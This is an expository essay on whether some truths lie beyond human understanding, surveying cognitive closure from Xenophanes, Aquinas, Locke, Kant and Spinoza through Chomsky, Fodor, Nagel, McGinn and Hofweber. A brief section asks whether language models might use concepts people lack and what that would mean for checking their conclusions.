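# Truths beyond human understanding: whether a superior mind could grasp what people cannot, and what that means for overseeing AI

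## What it means for a truth to be out of a mind's reach

Some philosophers hold that there are truths no human being could ever grasp, because the human mind cannot form the concepts needed to think them. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn have all defended versions of this view since the 1970s. Opponents reply that the idea makes no sense, or that people equipped with writing, mathematics and computers face no such barrier. Researchers in artificial intelligence have recently begun to ask whether a trained system might work with concepts that people lack.

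A squirrel can represent a good deal about its surroundings, but it cannot represent the fact that social media are central to present-day marketing. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2016) uses this example to raise the possibility that there are also facts people cannot represent. The inference from the squirrel's case to ours is known as the argument from analogy.

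Hofweber calls a fact ineffable if human beings cannot, even in principle, represent it in thought or language. This is narrower than the everyday use of the word. Someone who says "I can't tell you how happy I am to see you" isn't describing an ineffable fact, because "extremely happy" states the fact well enough, even if it doesn't make the listener feel the happiness. A camera might record a scene that nobody could put into concepts, but the definition doesn't cover pictures, which are accurate or inaccurate rather than true or false like thoughts and sentences.

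People can discuss ineffable facts, which are facts that nobody can state, without paradox. They can say various true things about such a fact, including that they cannot state it. In a companion paper, *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2016), Hofweber accepts that an object about which nobody could say anything true would be paradoxical, because "nobody can say anything true about it" would then be a truth about it. Since nobody can give an example of an ineffable fact, anyone who believes in such facts has to argue for them in general terms.

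### Missing evidence, too much material and alien facts

To know a fact, a person has to represent it in thought and have good reason to think the representation is correct. Ignorance can come from a failure at either step. Hofweber's example of a failure at the second is whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even. Anyone who can count understands the question, and it has a right answer, but nobody is going to find it because scientists can only estimate the total. Live Science's *1.7 billion Tyrannosaurus rexes walked the Earth before going extinct* reports a 2021 estimate of up to 2.5 billion animals and a later one of 1.7 billion.

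Hofweber calls a failure at the first step deep ignorance. People are deeply ignorant of a fact if they cannot in principle represent it. They then cannot ask whether it holds, and more evidence would not help. Every ineffable fact is therefore unknowable, but many unknowable facts, like the one about the dinosaurs, are easy to state.

A fact can also be out of reach because it is too long, such as the fact that lists everybody's phone number. ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025), a summary of statistics from the United Nations telecommunications agency, counts 9.2 billion mobile subscriptions. A person reading out one number a second, without sleep, would need about 290 years. Hofweber's larger example is the exact distance between every grain of sand on earth and every other grain. He estimates that there are about 10²⁴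 grains, which makes roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. No one will ever think that whole fact through, but the distance between any one pair is easy to understand, and the whole fact is only a very long list of such distances joined by "and".

Hofweber calls such facts de facto ineffable, because we could grasp them with more time and memory. A completely ineffable fact would stay out of reach even if both were unlimited, because it would be too alien for the human mind, whereas the facts about the sand are only too complex. The two are easy to confuse. In a short popular piece for Oxford University Press (2017), Hofweber imagines a creature with a brain the size of a truck that can represent more of reality than we can. If the larger brain only added memory, the creature could remember more phone numbers and more facts about the sand, but it would have no kind of thought that we cannot have. It would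 need new kinds of concept for that, and a larger brain does not guarantee them. Hofweber concedes that it is not completely clear how to make "in principle" precise beyond the plain cases of time and memory.

Missing words are easier to overcome than missing concepts. In *Ineffability*, the philosopher Sebastian Gäb (2020) imagines a small mathematical language with signs only for the natural numbers, addition and subtraction. Nobody can write "3 × 3 = 9" or "5 − 7 = −2" in it until signs for multiplication and negative numbers are added. Gäb calls this limit of a particular language weak ineffability. Strong ineffability arises when a type of mind cannot form the concept that a new sign would have to express, so adding signs does not help. A different type of mind might form that concept without difficulty.

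Hofweber proposes an "incommunicability test" to tell strong cases of ineffable facts from weak ones. Suppose a creature that can represent a fact has also mastered our language and tries as hard as it can to tell us that fact. If it could succeed, the fact is not ineffable in the sense that interests him. The test rules out some apparent examples. Some theories hold that people can think about a particular object only if a causal chain connects them to it, which would exclude any object too far away for its light to reach us. But a visitor who had a name for the object could pass the name on to us, as earlier speakers passed on the name "Socrates".

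Hofweber lets the visitor lend people names for objects but not for whole facts or propositions. If the visitor could name an entire alien proposition "Zeta", people who said "Zeta is true" would be saying something equivalent to that proposition without knowing what it was. Once people can borrow names for objects, the remaining candidates for truths beyond human reach are, in his view, facts whose structure no human thought or sentence shares.

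### One brain, or people with their tools

The phrase "the human mind" doesn't specify whose mind is meant or what equipment it has. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) uses the senses as an example. The naked eye cannot detect ultraviolet light, X-rays or radio waves, but scientists have built instruments that turn all of these into something people can see or hear. Whether people are closed to ultraviolet light therefore depends on whether one counts the instruments.

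The same goes for thinking. No scientist could model the planet's climate in their head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle physicists found at CERN in 2012, although Boudry and colleagues would say that the scientific community as a whole does. So a limit on one unaided brain need not limit people who have mind extensions, meaning tools, notations, instruments and the division of labour. The claim that a truth is out of human reach is much stronger if it covers people with these extensions, and writers on the subject do not always say whether it does.

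### Cognitive closure

The usual technical term for a mind's inability to grasp something is cognitive closure, which McGinn introduced in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is relative to the type of mind. In McGinn's illustration, a monkey may be able to grasp something a rat cannot, and we may be able to grasp something a monkey cannot.

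A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it. McGinn argues this from perception, where nobody disputes it. The invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible part, and would be even if no creature had ever formed a concept of them. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, yet they contain electrons. McGinn notes that this reasoning assumes realism, the view that the world is what it is whatever anyone can think about it. An idealist, who holds that reality depends in some way on minds, need not accept it. The possibility of closure alone is also not a reason to believe in any particular hidden property.

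A mind that cannot grasp an answer may still be able to ask the question. McGinn describes a mind of the kind the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described, in which every idea is a copy of some perception. Such a mind could not form the concept of an atom, since it never perceives one, and so could not explain anything that atoms explain. It might still notice that something needed explaining, and stay puzzled forever. McGinn believes people are in this position about how the brain gives rise to consciousness. This is consistent with Hofweber's point that deep ignorance prevents people from asking whether a fact obtains, because people could ask "what explains this?" and still be unable to form the thought that is the answer, or to wonder whether that thought is true.

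Some things that people will never find out are not cases of closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, extract three conditions for closure from McGinn's discussion. The obstacle must lie in the mind, it must hold in principle, and it must be complete, so that no true theory of the thing is available at all. Events beyond the edge of the visible universe fail the first condition, because no being in our location could observe them, however clever it was. The outcomes of chance processes also fail it, if nature contains real chance, because even a perfect mind could not predict them with certainty. A problem that scientists leave unsolved for lack of money or interest fails the second condition.

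### Stating a theory and grasping it

McGinn's definition mentions both grasping a property and understanding a theory, as if they were much the same. Vlerick and Boudry think it conflates two problems. Representational closure is being unable, in principle, to produce the true theory of something. Psychological closure is being unable, in principle, to grasp the true theory intuitively, even when people can write it down and test it.

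A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, illustrates the gap between representing something and picturing it. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, describe its symmetries, and calculate the shadows it would cast in three dimensions. Probably none of them can picture one as they picture a cube. Physicists probably can't picture curved space-time either, though they represent it well enough for satellite navigation to depend on their calculations. Vlerick and Boudry's later paper with Edis calls the same idea "imaginative closure" instead of "psychological closure", because they had decided that "psychological" was too broad.

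Vlerick and Boudry distinguish four predicaments, based on whether people can state the true theory and whether they have a theory they can grasp.

| Can people state the true theory? | What can they grasp? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The geometry of an ordinary cube |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once |
| No | A false theory | Ptolemy's astronomy, with the sun circling the earth |
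| No | Not the true theory, even if someone handed it to them | No human example is possible; for a squirrel, the role of social media in marketing |

Vlerick and Boudry use Ptolemy's system as an example because his followers understood it very well even though it was false. But people later found the true account, so those astronomers only lacked it for a time and were not, strictly speaking, closed to it. A stricter example would be McGinn's verdict on philosophers who say they have explained consciousness. He holds that they understand their theories, but that the theories are wrong and the right one is out of human reach. The dispute is about whether that verdict is correct.

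Superposition is also only a candidate for psychological closure, because people who are baffled by it now may not always be. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave, but they find the behaviour impossible to make sense of. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observed that common sense was once offended just as badly by the ideas that the earth moves, that microscopic organisms kill people and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

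### The same question about machines

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which people call large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "alien". A model might be far more capable than people in ways they can recognise, have goals that conflict with ours but that we can describe, or produce ideas that scientists were unlikely to come up with but can follow once they see them. None of these is a case of closure, because none involves a concept that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a stronger possibility, that a model might represent and use a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. They treat whether any model does so as an open empirical question.

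They add that researchers could locate such a distinction inside a model, measure when it is active and alter the model's behaviour by changing it, without being able to say what the distinction is. Finding one would not show closure in McGinn's sense, because people may be able to learn a concept they lack today. Gäb's contrast between a gap in a language and a limit of a mind also applies here.

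The first question is whether there are truths that human beings cannot represent or cannot grasp. The second is whether another mind could have them. Answering yes to the first does not settle the second, since an ineffable fact would exist whether or not anything could think it. The third is what people should do if a machine did have such truths. The answer may depend on which kind of closure they faced. People might still find ways to check a machine's conclusion if they could state it without grasping it. If they could not state it at all, they would have only the machine's behaviour and its record to go on.

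## Older accounts of a truth reserved for higher minds

Long before McGinn defined cognitive closure, philosophers described gods, angels and distant creatures that know what people cannot. They disagreed about what those minds have that ours lack, and so about what kind of limit we face. On some accounts, people could state the hidden truth but never be sure of it, while on others they could not even form the thought.

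### Being certain, and seeing everything at once

The Greek poet Xenophanes of Colophon, who lived in the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE, left an early account of the limits of human knowledge in four lines of verse known as fragment B34. He wrote that no man has seen the clear truth about the gods and all the other things he discusses, and that no one ever will. He added that people have only opinion, and that even someone who happened to describe things exactly as they are would not know it.

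The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* explains the word "clear" through the historian Herodotus, who used it for what a person can confirm by going to look, as he did when he sailed to Tyre to see a temple of Heracles. Nobody could visit the gods in this way, or check in all places and at all times the claim of earlier Greek thinkers that a single material underlies everything. Lesher (2024) likewise takes Xenophanes to separate perceiving events directly from knowing the sure truth about far-off matters. The ancient sceptics, who preserved parts of the fragment, took it to make a stronger claim and counted Xenophanes as their founder.

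On the milder reading, people can think the truth and even believe it but cannot verify it, as with the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived, so this is not closure. Xenophanes also described a greatest god, unlike mortals in body and thought, who perceives with every part of himself. Such a god would not need to travel to check anything, although Xenophanes does not draw that conclusion in any surviving verse. He also warned that people picture gods in their own image, and that horses and oxen, if they had hands, would draw gods like horses and oxen. This warning applies to every higher mind described below, since people described them all.

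In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, the theologian Thomas Aquinas gave angels a different advantage. He held that a mind understands a thing through a form, a likeness of that thing in the intellect. People collect forms gradually through their senses, while angels, who have no bodies, receive theirs from God along with their nature. The higher an angel stands, the fewer forms it needs and the more each one covers. Aquinas compares this to the way some people need every detail explained while others grasp many things from a few. God needs no forms, because he knows everything through his own essence.

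Aquinas considers the objection that general knowledge is usually vaguer than detailed knowledge. Someone who knows only that a man is an animal knows little about him, but Aquinas answers that this is because the person knows only the general feature. An angel's single form for "animal" would let it know each species of animal, including what sets that species apart. In a later part of the same work, *Of the Mode of Angelic Knowledge*, he adds that angels do not reason step by step. An angel that grasps a principle sees at once everything that follows from it, so it can follow a logical argument but doesn't need one to reach the conclusion.

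An angel that saw every theorem of geometry in the axioms might still know no theorem that people could not eventually prove. In Hofweber's terms, its extra knowledge could be only de facto ineffable for us. Aquinas thought the gap was wider. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he argues that an angel's intellect exceeds a man's by more than the ablest philosopher's exceeds the plainest man's. He says the plain man would be mad to call the philosopher's propositions false because he could not understand them, and that people would be even more foolish to suspect a revelation brought by angels for the same reason.

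Aquinas's comparison of the plain man with the philosopher is weaker than he needs, because both have the same type of mind and the plain man might have followed the philosophy with enough schooling. His argument also shows only that failing to understand a claim is a poor reason to call it false. People would still need a reason to believe it, and he looked for one in miracles.

### Parts of reality that people never meet

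The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza held that there is only one substance, which he called God or Nature, and that it has infinitely many attributes. An attribute is a basic way of being that expresses what the substance is. People know two of them, thought and extension, which means taking up space. They have no idea what any of the others is like.

Spinoza derives this from his theory of the mind. A human mind, he holds, is the idea of a human body, so it can know only what that idea contains or implies. The body belongs to extension and the idea to thought. Nothing about one attribute follows from another, so people cannot reason from the two they know to a third. His friend Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus asked why the mind perceives its body only as something extended if each thing is supposed to exist under every attribute. Spinoza replied in *Letter 68 (66) Spinoza to Tschirnhausen*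 (1675) that the ideas of one thing under its different attributes make up infinitely many minds, and that these ideas have no connection with one another.

Melamed (2017), in *A Substance Consisting of an Infinity of Attributes*, imagines a twin of Spinoza who exists under a third attribute and whose own *Ethics* leaves out extension. The twin would not be wiser than Spinoza, since it could no more know extension than we can know the third attribute. Only God's infinite intellect contains ideas of everything. The twin could not attempt Hofweber's incommunicability test, because on Spinoza's theory its mind has no connection with ours.

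The philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubted that Spinoza was committed to any unknown attributes. He argued that "infinite" in Spinoza means little more than "all", so a God with two attributes would have infinite attributes if only two were possible. In reply, Melamed cites Spinoza's 1674 statement that he did not know even most of God's attributes. If the two he knew were less than half, there must be at least five. Melamed has the stronger case about what Spinoza believed. But Spinoza's main ground for the belief was his definition of God as absolutely infinite, and a reader who rejects that definition has little reason to accept the extra attributes.

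John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), starts from ordinary experience instead. He compares the mind at birth to white paper and argues that all its ideas come from the senses or from noticing its own operations. A child who saw only black and white until he grew up would have no idea of scarlet, just as someone who has never tasted a pineapple has no idea of its flavour. In Locke's view, people can combine the simple ideas they have but cannot invent a new simple idea.

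Locke concludes in the third chapter of Book IV that creatures in other parts of the universe may have more senses and faculties than we do, or better or different ones, and so may have ideas we cannot imagine. Someone who denies this because he has no notion of such ideas is reasoning like a blind man who denies that sight exists. Locke adds that the blindness of a mole is no argument against the sharp sight of an eagle. McGinn later drew on Locke in his argument for closure.

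Locke's blind man can still learn a lot about colour, such as that blood and ripe tomatoes are both red, and that light of different wavelengths looks different to other people. But he doesn't know what red looks like, and philosophers disagree about whether he lacks a fact or only an experience.

Locke thought that the limits of the senses kept people from knowing more than this. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, he argues that people have no idea of the "real essence" of gold, the inner constitution that makes it gold, and so cannot be certain that all gold is yellow. He thought that if they could perceive the smallest parts of a material, they might predict its effects as a watchmaker predicts those of a watch. Human senses are no sharper than they were in 1690, but chemists have used instruments and mathematics to work out the structure of gold atoms and even why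 the metal is yellow. In this case, the limit applied to people without such tools.

### A mind without senses or concepts

Immanuel Kant thought that even a creature with many more senses would be no closer to knowing things as they are. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, second edition 1787), he argues that human knowledge depends on two abilities. Sensibility is the ability to be affected by objects. It supplies intuitions, Kant's term for direct awareness of particular things, and arranges them in space and time. Understanding is the ability to think about those things with concepts. Sensation gives concepts something to apply to, but it does not amount to knowledge of an object without them.

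His *Prolegomena* (1783), a shorter introduction to the same ideas, gives a simple example. Someone notices that the sun shines on a stone and that the stone then grows warm. To judge that the sun *warms* the stone, he has to add the concept of a cause, which he doesn't see. Cause and substance are two of the twelve "categories", the basic concepts that human understanding applies to what the senses perceive.

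Kant concludes that people know things only as they appear under these conditions, and not what he calls things in themselves. He also says that nobody can explain why people have exactly these categories, or why they perceive only in space and time. He allows that other finite creatures might have a different form of sensibility, although people cannot tell whether any do. Such creatures, and Locke's too, would still know only appearances of their own sort, because objects would have to affect them before they could know anything about them.

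Kant uses the term "intuitive intellect" for a mind that would know things as they are. He approaches the idea through theology (B71–72). Theologians deny that God exists in space and time, so they must also deny that God perceives things in space and time. His awareness also cannot depend on objects affecting him, since he depends on nothing. It would have to be "original", which means that it would give its objects their existence. Kant adds that a divine understanding would produce objects by representing them, rather than receive them and then think about them (B145). The categories would have no meaning for it, because they are rules for a mind that has to put together material it gets from elsewhere.

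A novelist decides the colour of her hero's eyes rather than discovering it, so she cannot be wrong about it. The comparison is rough, since a novelist works with concepts and her hero isn't real. But it suggests why Kant thought such a mind would know its objects exactly as they are, because nothing in them would come from any other source.

In section 76 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant argues that people distinguish the possible from the actual only because conceiving of a thing and encountering it take two separate abilities. They can form the concept of a golden mountain, for example, without ever meeting one. An intuitive intellect could not do this, because whatever it thought of would exist, so it would have no use for the idea that something might have been otherwise. Kant's higher mind would therefore lack some of our distinctions, whereas Aquinas's angels can at least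 follow our arguments.

In section 77, Kant contrasts human understanding with an intuitive intellect. Human understanding starts from general concepts and needs experience to fill in the particulars. The concept of a tree, for example, does not settle how many leaves the tree in the garden has. An intuitive intellect would start from the whole thing and see every part in it. Kant uses this contrast to explain why living things puzzle people. People can understand how parts produce a whole, as when grains of silt build up a river delta. In an animal, the parts also seem to depend on the whole, and people can make sense of that only by imagining that a plan of the whole came first. An intuitive intellect might understand this dependence without imagining a plan, so the appearance of purpose in nature could come from the way people have to think.

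Kant was confident about this limit. In section 75 he calls it absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws alone, without any purpose. After Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, the biologist Ernst Haeckel declared that Darwin was that Newton. Kant's defenders answer that natural selection takes for granted organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves, and that Kant was puzzled by how such organisms are possible at all. Even if they are right, biologists have explained far more about grass than Kant expected. His example is a reason to be cautious about naming a particular thing that people will never understand.

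Kant claims that the idea of an intuitive intellect contains no contradiction and helps people to see their own understanding as one possible kind among others, but he does not claim that such an intellect exists. It is doubtful that this intellect would possess any truths that people lack. It would not make judgements, so it would have none of the true or false thoughts that could represent one of Hofweber's ineffable facts. On Kant's account, people instead lack a way of knowing that uses no statements at all.

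### Whether people should want the whole truth

Locke thought that God fitted human senses to human needs, and a man with eyes as sharp as a microscope would cope badly with ordinary life. The German playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing went further and wrote that he would turn down the whole truth if God offered it to him.

Lessing wrote this during a dispute about the resurrection. In the 1770s he published parts of a secret treatise by the late scholar Hermann Samuel Reimarus, who accused the apostles of hiding Christ's body and inventing the resurrection. Johann Heinrich Ress, a clergyman and neighbour of Lessing's, anonymously published a defence of the Bible's account in 1777. According to the introduction to Lessing's *Philosophical and Theological Writings*, Ress treated the treatise's unnamed author as malicious and wilfully obtuse. Lessing answered with *Eine Duplik* ("A Rejoinder")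 in 1778, and Ress published a further reply the next year (Fine 2020, *Lessing, Duplik*).

Lessing did not share all of Reimarus's conclusions, but he objected to the charge that Reimarus had argued in bad faith. He wrote that a man who argues honestly and carefully for a falsehood he believes is worth far more than one who defends the truth out of prejudice and slanders his opponents. In his view, people get their worth from sincerely trying to reach the truth, while possessing it makes them placid, lazy and proud. Lessing imagines God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the constant drive to seek it, on condition that the seeker will err forever. Told to choose, Lessing would humbly take the left hand and say that pure truth is for God alone.

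This is an argument for tolerance and honest inquiry. It assumes a complete truth that people can only approximate, but it doesn't show that people are incapable of grasping it. In the story, God offers that truth, and Lessing seems able to accept it. "For God alone" could mean that people cannot hold the whole truth or that it would be bad for them, and Lessing's remark about laziness fits the second reading better. His choice is hard to defend if the seeker must err forever, unless the errors get smaller.

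In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), Lessing compares divine revelation to an arithmetic teacher who tells pupils the answer in advance. The answer guides their work, but pupils who were content with it would never learn to calculate. He writes that revelation gives people only what their reason would have reached by itself, but sooner, although a later paragraph seems to contradict this.

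### Whether anyone can know where the limit is

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel thought that philosophers who set a limit to human knowledge contradict themselves. In section 60 of his *Encyclopaedia Logic*, written against Kant, he argues that nobody can recognise something as a limit or a defect without already being beyond it. A stone is not aware of its limits, but an animal in pain feels that something is wrong because it has some sense of being whole. Likewise, people who call their knowledge "finite" must already have an idea of knowledge that is not finite to compare it with. Kant had described the intuitive intellect in some detail before declaring that people cannot think as it does. Hegel had complained in *Faith and Knowledge* (1802) that Kant found the true idea of reason there and turned back from it.

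The usual reply is that people can know that a limit exists without knowing what lies beyond it. They need some idea of what is there, but a very rough one is enough. Locke's blind man can discover that sighted people tell ripe fruit from unripe across a room. He then knows that they have a sense he lacks and roughly what it does for them, but not what red looks like. Kant had already given a similar answer in the *Prolegomena*, where he says that reason can recognise its own boundary and that something lies beyond it, but can never know what that something is in itself.

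Hegel thought the thin idea was worthless. He argues in section 44 that a thing in itself is only what remains when someone thinks away every feature of an object, and that nothing is easier to know, because it has no content. This objection doesn't hold for every thin idea, since the blind man's idea of sight is thin but far from empty. It is stronger against philosophers who say a lot about what they have declared unknowable. Spinoza holds that things follow one another in the same order under every attribute, including those he knows nothing else about. Kant says that things in themselves affect our senses, although he holds that people can use the concept of a cause to gain knowledge only of appearances. Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi criticized Kant for this in 1787. Present-day philosophers have a related dispute about what human language can express.

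The reply to Hegel shows that a mind could discover its own limit from the inside, but it gives no reason to think that the human mind has one. The blind man can test what sighted people tell him, but humans have no higher mind to consult, so anyone arguing for a human limit has to find the evidence in humans or in animals that know less.

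## The case that evolved minds have fixed limits

In an 1881 letter that Vlerick and Boudry quote, Charles Darwin admitted to a "horrid doubt" about whether anyone should trust the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals. He worried that human beliefs might be false. Some twentieth-century writers concluded from the same ancestry that people might never arrive at some truths, because they regard the mind as a biological organ and no organ can do everything.

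Critics call this position "mysterianism", a name that Chomsky thinks makes a truism sound foolish. He argues that if humans are part of the organic world, their capacity to understand has a fixed scope and limits, like everything else in it. The philosopher Erhan Demircioğlu quotes this remark at the start of *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016), which defends the main argument for the position.

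### Why an ability should bring a limit with it

Chomsky starts with how children learn to speak. A child hears a limited number of sentences and within a few years can understand and produce sentences that nobody has said before. Any limited set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, so a child who considered all of them would never settle on one. Chomsky concludes that children are born with a language faculty that limits them to grammars of a certain kind. This restriction makes learning possible, but it also means that no child could pick up certain possible languages in the ordinary way, however much of them the child heard.

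He compares this to the growth of the body. The genes that lead a human embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and an embryo that could develop in any direction would not develop into anything in particular.

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky extends the idea to science. Many theories fit any set of data, yet scientists often find a good one after considering only a few. He suggests that people's capacity for forming scientific theories allows only some kinds of theory to occur to them. They make progress when the true theory is one of those kinds. Evolution did not ensure this, so Chomsky regards success as partly luck. He calls the questions that people have the capacity to answer "problems", even if they might remain unsolved for centuries, and the rest "mysteries". According to McGinn, Chomsky suggested that the causes of human behaviour are a mystery in this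 sense.

The argument is weakest where it moves from one faculty to the whole mind. Chomsky accepts that a linguist might slowly work out, with pencil and paper, the grammar of a language that no child could pick up, as physicists work out the structure of the atom. A limit on the language faculty therefore limits the person only if the person's other abilities cannot make up for it.

Fodor addressed this gap in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argues that people see and understand speech with "modules", specialised systems that work fast and without using most of what the person knows. Deciding what to believe is different, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. At the end of the book (pages 119–129), Fodor argues that this general ability does not free a mind from limits. He calls a mind "epistemically bounded" if the way it is organised puts significant limits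 on the beliefs it can entertain. In his view, almost any serious theory of the mind implies that people are bounded in this way. He knew of no account of where concepts come from that avoided a starting stock of some kind, whether sensations, as Hume held, or inborn concepts, and people can think only of what they can build out of that stock.

Fodor is right that a mind has to start with something. But a small set of starting elements doesn't always leave much out, since two symbols are enough to write any text in a computer's memory. Fodor would need to show that the elements humans start with, and the ways humans can combine them, leave out something important, and his general argument doesn't identify anything. He makes the conclusion that human minds have fixed limits sound less strange by pointing out that everyone already accepts such limits in other species. For example, nobody would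 take seriously a proof from first principles that spiders could discover the true science.

### The argument from analogy

Nagel and Hofweber both develop this comparison with other creatures into an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A simpler creature can represent some facts, but it cannot in principle represent others that people can. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece.
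2. The facts that the creature misses are there whether or not anyone represents them.
3. The human mind is like the simpler mind in the relevant way. It is also a biological product, and its structure determines what it can represent.
4. There could therefore be a creature that stands to us as we stand to the honeybee, and it could give examples of facts that we cannot represent.
5. Those facts would be there even if the creature did not exist.
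6. People should therefore expect that some facts are ineffable for them.

Hofweber describes this as a ladder. A creature on any rung can list facts that are beyond those below it, but not the facts that are beyond itself. Some creature might be at the top, able to represent everything, but people would need a reason to think they are that creature.

A critic can question the first premise by arguing that a honeybee may have no concepts at all, only internal states that carry information as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. The bee would then have no thoughts, rather than fewer thoughts than we do. Hofweber replies that there is still a scale, and that creatures further along it might have both thoughts we cannot have and some higher kind of representation. But someone who accepts the scale up to human beings can still ask why it should continue past them.

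Nagel's version, in chapter VI of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), avoids this difficulty because it compares people with other people. Someone with a permanent mental age of nine can never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. If everyone were like this, Nagel argues, general relativity would still be true. If one of them suspected that some truths were beyond them all, he would be right, even if his friends convinced him the idea made no sense. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position. He calls the opposite view a form of idealism, since it makes what exists depend on what minds like ours could conceive.

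Nagel's people can speak and ask questions, so a critic cannot attribute their limit to a lack of language. It is less clear that there is a kind of concept they lack. They might fail to follow Gödel's proof because they cannot keep enough of it in mind at once, in which case the theorem would be only de facto ineffable for them. Nagel's example is more convincing evidence that a whole community could have a limit and be persuaded that it has none.

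The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects to the third premise. He accepts that chimpanzees can think about things that dogs cannot, and people about things that chimpanzees cannot, but he denies that this is evidence of a human limit. He argues that animals cannot understand the questions they fail to answer, whereas people can in principle understand every sentence of their language. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he appeals to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best account of free will in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. Dennett asks why people couldn't understand that book if they could understand each of its sentences.

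The library must contain a best English book on free will, but that book need not be correct. It can be correct only if the solution can be stated in English, which Dennett's opponents doubt.

Demircioğlu replies to Dennett by distinguishing two kinds of closure in animals. In linguistic closure, an animal cannot grasp something because it cannot understand questions about it. In non-linguistic closure, it cannot grasp something for reasons unrelated to its lack of questions. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, gives Demircioğlu's example of colour-blind animals, which are closed to redness, but not because they fail to understand questions about red. Other animals know smells that we don't, without asking questions about them. People's ability to ask questions therefore does not protect them from non-linguistic closure.

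This reply saves the analogy, but the analogy now supports only a narrower conclusion. The examples are qualities that an animal would have to sense, and people can often use instruments to detect what they cannot sense. The colour-blind animal, like Locke's blind man, may also be missing only an experience and not a fact. Demircioğlu claims only that the analogy makes human closure plausible enough to take seriously. He compares it to an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that there might be life on other planets because, like the earth, they are lit by the sun and some have moons. Reid's argument was a good reason to look for such life but gave little reason to be confident that it existed.

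Hofweber presents the argument from analogy as the most forceful argument for ineffable facts, but he rejects it. He thinks that the range of possible facts depends on human language, though which of them are true does not. If so, the creature in step 4 could have better spaceships than ours but could not represent more facts than we can. Most philosophers do not share this view, which depends on what people are doing when they talk about facts.

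### Whether a perfect match would be a coincidence

Hofweber's second argument, which doesn't involve other creatures, starts from the apparent difference between the facts and what people can represent. If people could represent every fact, the two would match exactly, and that match would need an explanation. Hofweber considers several explanations.

One way humans might be able to understand everything is by luck. The world might happen to be simple enough for us, or our ancestors' ability to understand it might have grown in stages and only just become complete in us. Both are possible, but nobody should expect either without evidence.

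Another explanation is that the world shaped our minds. People who saw cliffs and predators accurately were more likely to survive, which explains why many human representations are accurate but not why they would be complete. Hofweber notes that human minds developed to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, some of which people needed to eat or avoid. Very small things behave quite differently, so he sees no reason why a mind that developed this way should be able to represent all of reality.

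A third explanation is that our minds shape the world, so that it contains nothing they cannot represent. This would explain the match, but it is hard to reconcile with evidence that electrons existed long before people did. Hofweber concludes that, on the usual picture of facts, we should not expect a perfect match.

His example of very small things also counts against him, since physicists have developed an accurate theory of them with minds that evolved to deal with medium-sized things. An opponent could explain the match between the facts and what people can represent by saying that language and mathematics may be general enough to represent anything, whatever our ancestors used their minds for. The coincidence argument puts the burden on the opponent to show this. But it cannot establish how much people are missing, because a single ineffable fact would be enough to make the match incomplete.

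### McGinn's example

Nobody understands how activity in the brain produces conscious experience, and McGinn thinks people never will. He argues that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but that people cannot form a concept of that property, so consciousness seems miraculous to us even though it isn't.

His first step is to compare consciousness with life. Living things came from lifeless matter, and people were right to expect a natural explanation of this before they had one. He thinks consciousness must have a natural explanation too, because otherwise it would be a miracle or a fact with no explanation. He calls the missing property "P" and thinks it might be quite simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, before language, so he suspects it evolved more easily than some things people already understand.

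The second step needs much more argument. McGinn thinks we could find P only by examining consciousness from the inside or studying the brain from the outside.

People know their own experiences directly, but introspection does not show them that these experiences depend on the brain. Someone with a toothache can attend to the pain for as long as they like without finding out how nerve cells produce it. McGinn thinks analysing the concept of pain would not help either, just as biologists could not have discovered how life began by thinking about the word "life".

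McGinn adds an argument from Nagel's example of bats, which find their way by the echoes of their own calls. People can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have, so they cannot conceive of what this is like for the bat. A full theory of how brains produce experience would have to explain the bat's experience too, so anyone who understood the theory would understand what it is like to be a bat. McGinn thinks this is impossible for us. His argument applies more to a general theory than to a theory of human consciousness. It also assumes that people could not use a theory that mentions an experience they have never had.

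Someone who looks at a living brain can see its shape, colour and texture, but not what the person is experiencing. McGinn argues that the senses show us things in space, and that no arrangement of parts in space could make it clear why there is an experience. He asks readers to imagine seeing a property of the brain that would make this clear, and predicts that they will fail.

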